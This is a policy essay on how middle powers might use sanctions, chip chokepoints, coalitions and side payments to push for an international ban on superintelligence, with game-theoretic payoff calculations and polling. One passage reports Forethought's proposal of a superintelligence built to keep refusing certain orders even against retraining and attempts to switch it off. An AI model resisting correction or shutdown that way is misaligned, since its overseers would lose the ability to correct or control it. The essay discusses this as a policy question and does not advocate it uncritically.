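Europe has spent years closing such gaps. Its eighteenth sanctions package, in July 2025, banned all transactions with another 22 Russian banks and listed suppliers to Russia's arms industry in China, Belarus and Turkey, according to *Escalating Deterrence* (Bortnik, 2025). The package also covered an Indian refinery partly owned by a Russian oil company. The EU and India, the pair that could activate the superintelligence agreement, were thus on different sides of the largest recent attempt at economic pressure. Turkey signed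 the September call on AI but never joined the sanctions on Russia.

EU sanctions also need the consent of every member government. Slovakia held up the eighteenth package of sanctions against Russia for weeks because of a dispute about Russian gas. Penalties for AI research could not be automatic if any one of the 27 governments could delay them, so the governments would have to give up that veto in advance.

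Even the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports sanctions and wants tougher measures against Russia, acknowledges in *Winning the Race of the Red Queen* (2025) that sanctions "have often disappointed when the stakes were high". A superpower that expected superintelligence to decide its future would consider the stakes very high.

Sanctions on Iran worked better for a time. With Russian and Chinese support, the UN restricted trade related to Iran's nuclear programme, and in 2012 the EU stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits on enriching uranium in return for sanctions relief. A coalition can therefore win concessions on a strategic technology, but this one included the United States and targeted a country with less than 1 percent of the world's GDP.

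The agreement with Iran also showed how much economic power the United States has over its allies. When Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018 and restored American sanctions, European governments tried to protect their companies' trade with Iran. Most large companies left Iran anyway, because they could not risk losing access to American customers and banks. Under the coalition draft, European governments would have to ask the same companies to choose Europe over the United States.

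At the minimum size for activation, the coalition would have a fifth of the world's GDP, while the United States and China together have more than two-fifths. Completely isolating them, the draft's strongest economic penalty, would probably cost the members more than it cost the two countries, because the rest of the world would remain free to trade with both sides. The members could still do damage by withholding a few products that nobody else makes, such as ASML's machines.

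### Could one superpower join against the other?

The draft predicts that a coalition would grow once it starts, because each new member would make trade inside the group more valuable and staying out more expensive. Eventually the United States or China could badly hurt its rival by joining, since almost every other country would then isolate the holdout economically. According to the draft, both powers might then give up the race to build superintelligence and compete to join the coalition first.

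This would work best if the United States moved first. Its membership would bring American chip designers into the coalition and make it much easier for allies such as Taiwan and South Korea to join. China could not easily replace their products.

If China moved first, it would add about 17 percent of the world's GDP and its control over rare earths, which helped it win concessions from Washington in 2025. But American labs could keep getting chips unless Taiwan and South Korea also took part, and that would require them to side with China against the United States, which protects them. The coalition's theory therefore works best if the United States moves first, though the coalition would find it harder to persuade than China.

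The first superpower to join would also have to stop its own work on superintelligence. If the coalition then failed to stop the other superpower, joining would have been a disastrous mistake. American and Chinese leaders would each want good evidence about the other country's secret projects before taking that risk.

Timing may be an even bigger problem, because sanctions become easier to accept as superintelligence gets closer. Suppose isolation cost the United States 5 percent of its GDP, or about $1.5 trillion, every year. If its leaders thought superintelligence was ten years away, they would expect to lose about $15 trillion before they had it, compared with only $3 trillion if they thought it was two years away.

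The authors think early diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough, but admit that even complete isolation could fail once a superpower believed superintelligence was within reach. A critic argued that American or Chinese leaders would accept enormous losses if they expected superintelligence in two to five years. One of the authors called the point reasonable and said it was why the draft included self-defence. The same author expected members to have to use at least some of the penalties, and hoped the strongest ones would slow both powers' AI programmes while middle powers prepared a military deterrent.

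That hope depends on which countries have joined. An embargo that included Taiwan and South Korea could stop the supply of new chips within months. An embargo by the EU and India might not slow the labs enough for Europe to build up its armed forces, which normally takes many years.

### Anton Leicht's criticism

The policy analyst Anton Leicht has published the most detailed criticism of the draft, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He praises the draft as "admirably honest" about what it would take to influence American and Chinese labs from outside. But he describes it as a plan to threaten a former ally's critical digital infrastructure, and thinks governments would never accept it. He also argues that it offers no "off-ramps", or ways to back down, and that any member that defected could expect a large reward.

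The draft offers the United States and China a way out, because they could join. Its members would find it harder to scale back. If Canada's government ran short of money or lost an election to opponents of the embargo, Canada could not reduce its commitment without starting to undo the whole arrangement.

Leicht also thinks promoting the draft could do harm. Governments that already struggle with defence and debt would distrust advisers who asked them to sacrifice national interests for a global mission. Americans would see foreigners trying to regulate American companies without American voters' consent, which could make them more hostile to AI safety in general. He would rather help middle powers protect themselves from the misuse of AI and from its effects on jobs.

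Recent declarations support his view of what governments want. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which six governments signed in November, aims at "safe adoption" and at making advanced AI "widely available to all". Under the coalition draft, the same governments would be asked to restrict imports of the leading models.

Leicht says middle powers in the semiconductor supply chain have real leverage and might use it if AI did them enough harm, even though doing so would be "economically suicidal". The draft's answer would be that superintelligence could kill everyone, so a government that understood the danger would see the embargo as self-preservation. One of its authors said in online discussions that leaders with weaker reasons for joining would be easy to tempt away.

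For that reason, much of ControlAI's work is briefing politicians. Amadori considers public awareness of the danger essential to a strong ban. He reports that more than 70 British politicians from several parties have asked their prime minister to lead an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence. He thinks smaller countries could start the effort and the United States could take over the negotiations later. If that happened, the coalition might never need its harshest penalties.

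Members could also start with a shared register of AI chips, which would be much less costly than an embargo. The Netherlands, Singapore and the UAE could begin by recording the chips in their own data centres. Scher and colleagues propose a similar staged approach for their own treaty, beginning with transparency and confidence-building before any binding limits on AI.

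## Reasons for these states to support or resist a ban

The UAE, Malaysia and most African governments are trying to bring more AI into their economies. A government could take the danger of superintelligence seriously and still hesitate to support a ban, because it would also lose some of the economic benefits it wants from AI. The coalition draft instead assumes that governments would want a ban once they understood the danger.

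### Danger without control

An uncontrolled superintelligence in Texas would threaten people in Peru as much as people in Texas. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute that such a system would strip all states of their sovereignty, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building superintelligence, since it could overpower any government's security forces. Miotti runs ControlAI, which helped produce the coalition draft.

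That argument, if it is right, applies to the United States as well, but Peru has a further reason to want a ban, because it cannot win the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists three dangers for a country that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may lead to war, and humanity may lose control of AI. The United States can hope to avoid all three, but Peru can't avoid the first, since someone else will certainly build superintelligence before it does. The winner might then be able to replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy that it controls.

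The lead could matter long before that. Anton Leicht, the critic of the coalition draft, thinks countries without frontier models will by default get all of AI's risks and very few of its benefits. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), an interview with Tom Reed of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he describes how a lead of a few months could compound. American companies could patent their AI's discoveries before Europeans made the same ones, improve their products sooner, and feed the results back into the next model. He accepts that a few months matter little while a new product takes two years to get out of a factory. But if factories speed up too, he expects European countries to end up unable to refuse American demands for land or military bases.

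Europe's access to American models has already proved unreliable. In early June 2026 the EU negotiated an agreement with Anthropic to let its cybersecurity agency use Mythos 5, according to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Within weeks, the American export-control order cut off the agency's access, along with everyone else's.

### The Vassal's Wager

A country that cannot win the race to superintelligence could support one that might. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". A middle power allies itself with the United States or China and hopes that its patron wins. This strategy was common in earlier conflicts, but here it succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, and avoids a devastating war with its rival.

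Suppose a Dutch official thinks the United States has a 60 percent chance of building superintelligence first, an 85 percent chance of keeping control of it if it does, and a 90 percent chance of avoiding war. If those chances are independent, a bet on the United States has a 46 percent chance of succeeding. Even if it succeeded, the Netherlands would have no way to resist anything the United States decided to do, including violating Dutch sovereignty.

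Past alliances gave weaker members more protection than they would have as allies of a country that gained a decisive strategic advantage from superintelligence. France withdrew its forces from NATO's military command in 1966 and remained an ally, because the United States still needed French help against the Soviet Union. A country with such an advantage would no longer need allies, and its allies would have no rival power to turn to.

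The wager can still be the best choice available to a country like Estonia, which needs American troops today, whatever happens with superintelligence later. Governments may also have less and less choice. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) argues that if Washington and Beijing share their best models only with trusted partners, middle powers will have to pick a patron. Poor countries may not have that option, because they have little to offer a patron.

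A state can support both its patron and a ban. Estonia signed the September call for control of frontier AI while remaining a loyal NATO member. But the two policies conflict when the patron opposes the ban, as the United States does now.

### What a ban would cost them

Countries that build no frontier models may still gain a great deal from them. AI needs factories, workers, customers and local knowledge before it can produce much of value, and most of these are outside the United States. Forethought therefore thinks it possible that most of the economic gain would go to other countries, and that AI companies would keep only a small part of it. Competition from cheaper models also prevents the best labs from charging customers anything close to what the models are worth to those customers. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* notes that MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, cost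 $1.15 per million output tokens when Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25.

Leicht expects the lag of about four months between the leading labs and their low-cost followers to grow. The followers learn partly by studying the best models, and this becomes harder if the labs and the American government keep those models to themselves.

A ban could delay medical advances that would save a very large number of lives. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them African children. If superintelligence would have ended malaria ten years sooner, a ban would mean about six million more deaths from that disease alone. MIRI's draft would keep specialised medical AI legal, so many discoveries would still come, but later. A health minister in Malawi could reasonably want a ban to last no longer than necessary.

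Countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment or host data centres would also lose income. ASML, SK Hynix and the Gulf's data centre developers have invested expecting demand for computing power to keep growing.

Losing American protection is a separate worry, and Washington may already be asking for exclusive loyalty on AI. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI in June 2026. Reuters reported on the draft that August but could not establish whether officials sent it. The draft describes the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment that no country can combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It doesn't name China, but it was probably aimed at a new Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members. A coalition that promised to withhold chip-making machines from American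 suppliers would plainly conflict with Washington's expectations.

Many governments also fear that a ban would make today's inequality permanent. The slow progress of disarmament under the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives them reason to distrust rules written by the United States and China. However, the AI race may also make inequality permanent. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that middle-income countries, including those in Latin America, could get stuck in low-value roles, such as hosting data centres that others control.

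Leicht also thinks a "superintelligence ban" is too vague to enforce. He would rather forbid AI systems from improving themselves in a closed loop, because governments could not monitor that process. He also argues that an equal slowdown would hurt the United States more than China, since the United States has bet much more of its economy on frontier AI. MIRI's limits on training compute partly address the objection about vagueness but not the one about China, which an American ally would hear often.

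### Helping the United States in return for access

Forethought advises middle powers to support the United States in a race with China and to insist on access to the best models in return. The United States needs their help because nobody knows which country would win. Forethought says middle powers should get the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. They could also host data centres, buy large stakes in the labs once these go public, and adopt American AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive for the companies selling it.

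The hard part is holding the United States to its side of the bargain once it is far ahead. Forethought proposes "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. It also wants allies to demand a superintelligence that would refuse to attack other countries or violate their sovereignty, whoever ordered it to.

That refusal would have to survive retraining, new laws, and an American army trying to switch the system off. Forethought admits that the United States would in effect have to hand over political and military power to an AI permanently, which might seem insane to Americans. Verifying that the refusal would hold would be like predicting who would win a civil war. Counting chips and inspecting data centres to verify a ban looks easy by comparison.

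The plan's weakness is that allies have the most leverage now, when few of them believe superintelligence is coming. Forethought expects that leverage to shrink each year as the United States pulls ahead. The plan could also make the danger worse, because a group of rich democracies openly helping the United States win would be a strong provocation to China. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into doing so.

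### An allied frontier model for $500 billion

Middle powers could also try to build their own frontier model. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, but stresses that his figures are rough.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to voters, industries and regions that might object | 80 |
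| Staff, including about 150 senior researchers | 65 |
| Buying European and Canadian AI companies for their teams | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the new sites open | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

The project would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join later. Governments would own it and provide most of its money, but it would operate like a private company. Leicht guesses that it could deploy a frontier model about two years after launch. In the June interview, he said that each six months of delay would raise the price by roughly $100 billion.

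The coalition would spend $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the largest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026. It could probably find the researchers, too. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), an Oxford proposal for a similar joint project, reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

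Leicht is more concerned about American pressure. The project would need Nvidia's chips, and the United States could block their sale. He suggests that members respond by threatening to withhold lithography machines, materials and possibly memory. Asking the United States to keep selling chips is a much smaller demand than asking it to stop building superintelligence. Even so, he concludes that "in the real world, none of this will happen", because no finance ministry would stake so much on a speculative technology.

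*The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, proposes a cheaper first step, in which middle powers pool their chokepoints to negotiate for access to American models. The coalition could try the larger project afterwards if it held together, and would have saved $500 billion if it broke up. guywj acknowledges that ASML has so far brought the Dutch more American pressure than influence.

Both plans compete with a ban for the same resources. A coalition that used ASML's machines to protect its own chip supply could not also withhold them to stop American labs, since its own lab would depend on the same chip factories as theirs. The allied project would also add another developer to the race, backed by governments that would be reluctant to stop after spending $500 billion. But a coalition with a frontier model would have something to trade, and the United States and China could hardly leave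 it out of the negotiations.

### Alignment and pooled capacity

Most governments will probably choose something less dramatic. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that countries specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge by using technology from several suppliers.

The Chatham House paper uses the UAE, with its Stargate deal, as its example of a country that aligns itself with a patron. It calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state", but warns that an aligned country has few options if its patron's priorities change. It advises governments to get the terms in writing and keep enough experts at home to be able to leave the arrangement. Written terms might have helped the EU's cybersecurity agency in June, but a contract with Anthropic would not have overridden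 an American export order.

Japan hedges by using American chips and cloud services while paying for Japanese-language models for government use. Hedging takes more skill than aligning with one supplier and can make every supplier suspicious, so Chatham House recommends it for technically strong countries that face no immediate threat to their existence.

Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool major training runs, computing power and other things that require scale, while keeping control of their own applications. It sees the best opening in AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers care who controls the system. It wants to rely on public purchasing. EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, compared with the €10 billion in public money on offer for the EU's new AI computing centres.

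A ban on superintelligence would leave much of this plan intact, because a model that runs a Japanese assembly line does not need to exceed human ability at everything. But the ban would still affect the developers of such models. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings suggests building on, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, together they could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about ten hours. Japan would find it much easier to sign a treaty that allowed higher limits for industrial models under inspection.

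### The game between two superpowers

Most critics of a ban say that no government would stop while its rival continued. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) uses game theory to argue that a government might stop out of self-interest. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement calling for a ban.

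In the game, two players represent the superpowers, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both get −C. Racing improves a player's chance of winning, but a player that wins after racing has a 15 percent risk of losing control. A player that wins after pausing has no such risk.

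A player with probability P of winning can therefore expect

P[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − P)[r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is the chance that its own superintelligence would be safe and r is the chance that its rival's would be. Each is 1 for a player that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

In a winner-takes-all race between two equal players, W is 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racing player's chance of winning rises to about 82 percent, provided there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6. A player should therefore keep to a mutual pause if it considers catastrophe more than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good.

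Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify. It becomes the better choice only when C exceeds about 8.9. The paper names the situations that result:

| Cost of catastrophe, C | What equal players do | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race | Preemption |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause | Trust |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever the other does | Safe Harmony |

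In a fourth situation, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the player behind it races to catch up. By the same formulas, this happens when the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. More uncertainty about how to build superintelligence and a smaller prize for winning each make pausing attractive at a lower C.

The model shows that racing isn't always the selfish choice, but that conclusion depends on what leaders believe about C. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control is rising, but their examples of government action include Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in 2025.

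The model includes only countries in the race. Roussel and colleagues leave a game with more racing countries to future work, and expect it would make a pause harder. But their formula also works for a country with no chance of winning. If both superpowers pause, the country gets 1 − W. If both race, it can expect 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C. The pause is better by 0.15(1 − W + C), which is positive whatever the cost of a catastrophe, so in this model a country outside the race always prefers a pause.

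That result comes too easily, because a pause has no downside in the model. One of the players still builds a safe superintelligence eventually, and the model leaves out deaths from diseases such as malaria during the delay.

### A calculation for a country outside the race

A fairer calculation has to count what the country would give up. Let the value of its future under a ban be 1. If the race continues, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves it with nothing. If the race ends well, its future is worth 1 + aG. G is the gain it would miss under a ban if it got a full share of superintelligence's benefits, and a is the fraction of that share it would really get. The country prefers the ban if

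1 > (1 − p)(1 + aG), which is the same as p > aG/(1 + aG).

The table applies this to four kinds of country. The shares are guesses. The last two columns show how likely a catastrophe has to be before the country prefers a ban. In the first of these, a full share of the benefits would double the value of the country's future (G = 1), and in the second it would make that future ten times as valuable (G = 9).

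| Kind of country | Assumed share, a | Prefers a ban above this risk, if value doubles | If value rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment supplier, such as the Netherlands | 50% | 33% | 82% |
| Data centre host, such as the UAE | 30% | 23% | 73% |
| Mineral exporter, such as the Congo | 10% | 9% | 47% |
| Poor country with only a vote, such as Malawi | 5% | 5% | 31% |

At the 15 percent risk that Roussel and colleagues assume, the Congo and Malawi would prefer a ban in the doubling case, while the Netherlands and the UAE would not. In the tenfold case, all four would want the race to continue. But ten times the income would not make people ten times better off, so the doubling case may be more realistic even if growth is very fast.

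The Netherlands gets the largest share of the gains from AI because it sells chipmaking machines and has companies that could use the technology. The UAE also earns money from AI, but its position depends more on American export licences. AI developers buy few of the Congo's minerals, and Malawi has little of the electricity, capital or industry it would need to turn inexpensive AI into economic growth. If better medicines reached Malawi quickly, its share might be much higher, and it would then tolerate more risk.

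The possibility of losing independence changes the Dutch answer more than the others. Suppose that, even if nobody loses control of superintelligence, there is a 30 percent chance that the winner dominates the Netherlands and leaves it with half of what its future would be worth under a ban. The average value of the Dutch future without a catastrophe then falls from 1.5 to 1.2 times its value under a ban, and the risk of catastrophe above which the Dutch prefer a ban falls from 33 to 17 percent. A ban that ended once superintelligence was safe would lower this threshold further, because the Dutch would give up only some years of benefits.

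A country that wants a ban could still lose more than it gains by working for one. Suppose that the risk is 40 percent and that the benefits would double the value of a country's future. A ban would then be worth 10 percent of that future to the Netherlands. If Dutch action on its own raised the chance of a ban by five percentage points, that action would be worth 0.5 percent of the Dutch future. At today's national income of about $1.3 trillion, that is $6.5 billion a year, less than ASML now sells in two months. On these assumptions, refusing to ship any chipmaking machines would lose the Netherlands more than it gained.

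Malawi would value a ban at 37 percent of its future, but its vote might raise the chance of a ban by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Malawi's economy is about $12 billion, so the vote is worth less than half a million dollars a year to it. The threat of a small cut in American aid would outweigh that. As in any coalition, governments are tempted to free ride unless each can make its contribution depend on the others'.

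### Public opinion outside the United States and China

Polls in rich countries suggest that many voters would accept a ban. In a YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults, 60 percent wanted to ban the development of AI that is smarter than humans, and 87 percent wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. Perrigo reported the survey in February 2025 in *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI*. British worry about AI has grown since then, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

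A Politico poll from September 2026 asked people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States about slowing AI. In each country, 45 to 51 percent thought AI had gone far enough and should slow down, while 31 to 40 percent wanted more powerful models, the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az reported. A larger share, 55 to 65 percent, rated the risk that AI destroys humanity as at least moderate.

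In a survey of Australians for Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), the most popular choice was regulation that protects people and still allows innovation. When respondents could not choose that option, 69 percent chose strict rules over minimal ones.

Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Western countries were among the more worried (Diego-Rosell 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). But a Pew survey, also of 37 countries, found that more people expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them (Lippert 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

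Opinion in Europe has also moved in both directions. Ipsos figures in the Stanford HAI report show that the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France between 2022 and 2025. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* argues that voters want guardrails and that a total ban would lose its appeal within one election cycle because people find AI useful.

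That is a good argument against banning AI, but a ban on superintelligence would let people keep the chatbots they already use. A politician would have to explain the difference constantly, especially now that Trump calls all AI "super intelligence". Pollsters could help by asking Indians, Nigerians and Indonesians specifically about superintelligence, because their general optimism about AI is weak evidence of whether they would accept a 15 percent chance of catastrophe to get more of it.

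### Side payments

Supporters of a ban could offer reluctant governments money, technology, a vote on the rules or military protection in return for joining. The right offer depends on what the country stands to lose by joining.

Money alone would not persuade the Netherlands if it expected half of a full share of the benefits and a 15 percent risk. By the calculation above, a ban would cost it 27.5 percent of its future, or more than $350 billion a year. If the Dutch also counted the risk of American domination, the loss would shrink to 2 percent, or about $26 billion a year, which is close to half of ASML's annual sales at its latest quarterly rate. A group of rich governments could afford to pay that much.

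South Korea and Taiwan would care more about defence than money. Only the United States could credibly promise to protect them in return for joining a ban. European allies might be able to offer Estonia some protection, such as permanently stationed troops, but they would need years to replace what the United States provides.

Under a ban, the UAE could keep part of its business by continuing to run existing models at the Abu Dhabi campus, subject to inspection, for customers across Africa and Asia. Parties to the ban could guarantee the campus enough work to pay for the buildings already finished, and could help the UAE with air defences against Iran. In return, the UAE would open the underground sites to inspectors and give up any plan to train larger models.

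The Democratic Republic of the Congo would need little compensation for a ban because it would lose few sales to AI developers. It would want help against Rwanda and money for refineries, but a coalition of middle powers would struggle to match what the United States already offers.

Malawi and other poor countries would be the cheapest to win over. They could ask for computing power, a vote on the rules, and medicines at cost, with the first medicines delivered before their obligations begin. The treaty could also fund the inspectors and customs officers it requires.

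The United States can also make side payments, and it has more to offer than anyone else. Supporters of a ban would do better to approach several suppliers together and make each promise depend on the others joining, so that the United States could not end the arrangement by paying one country to refuse.
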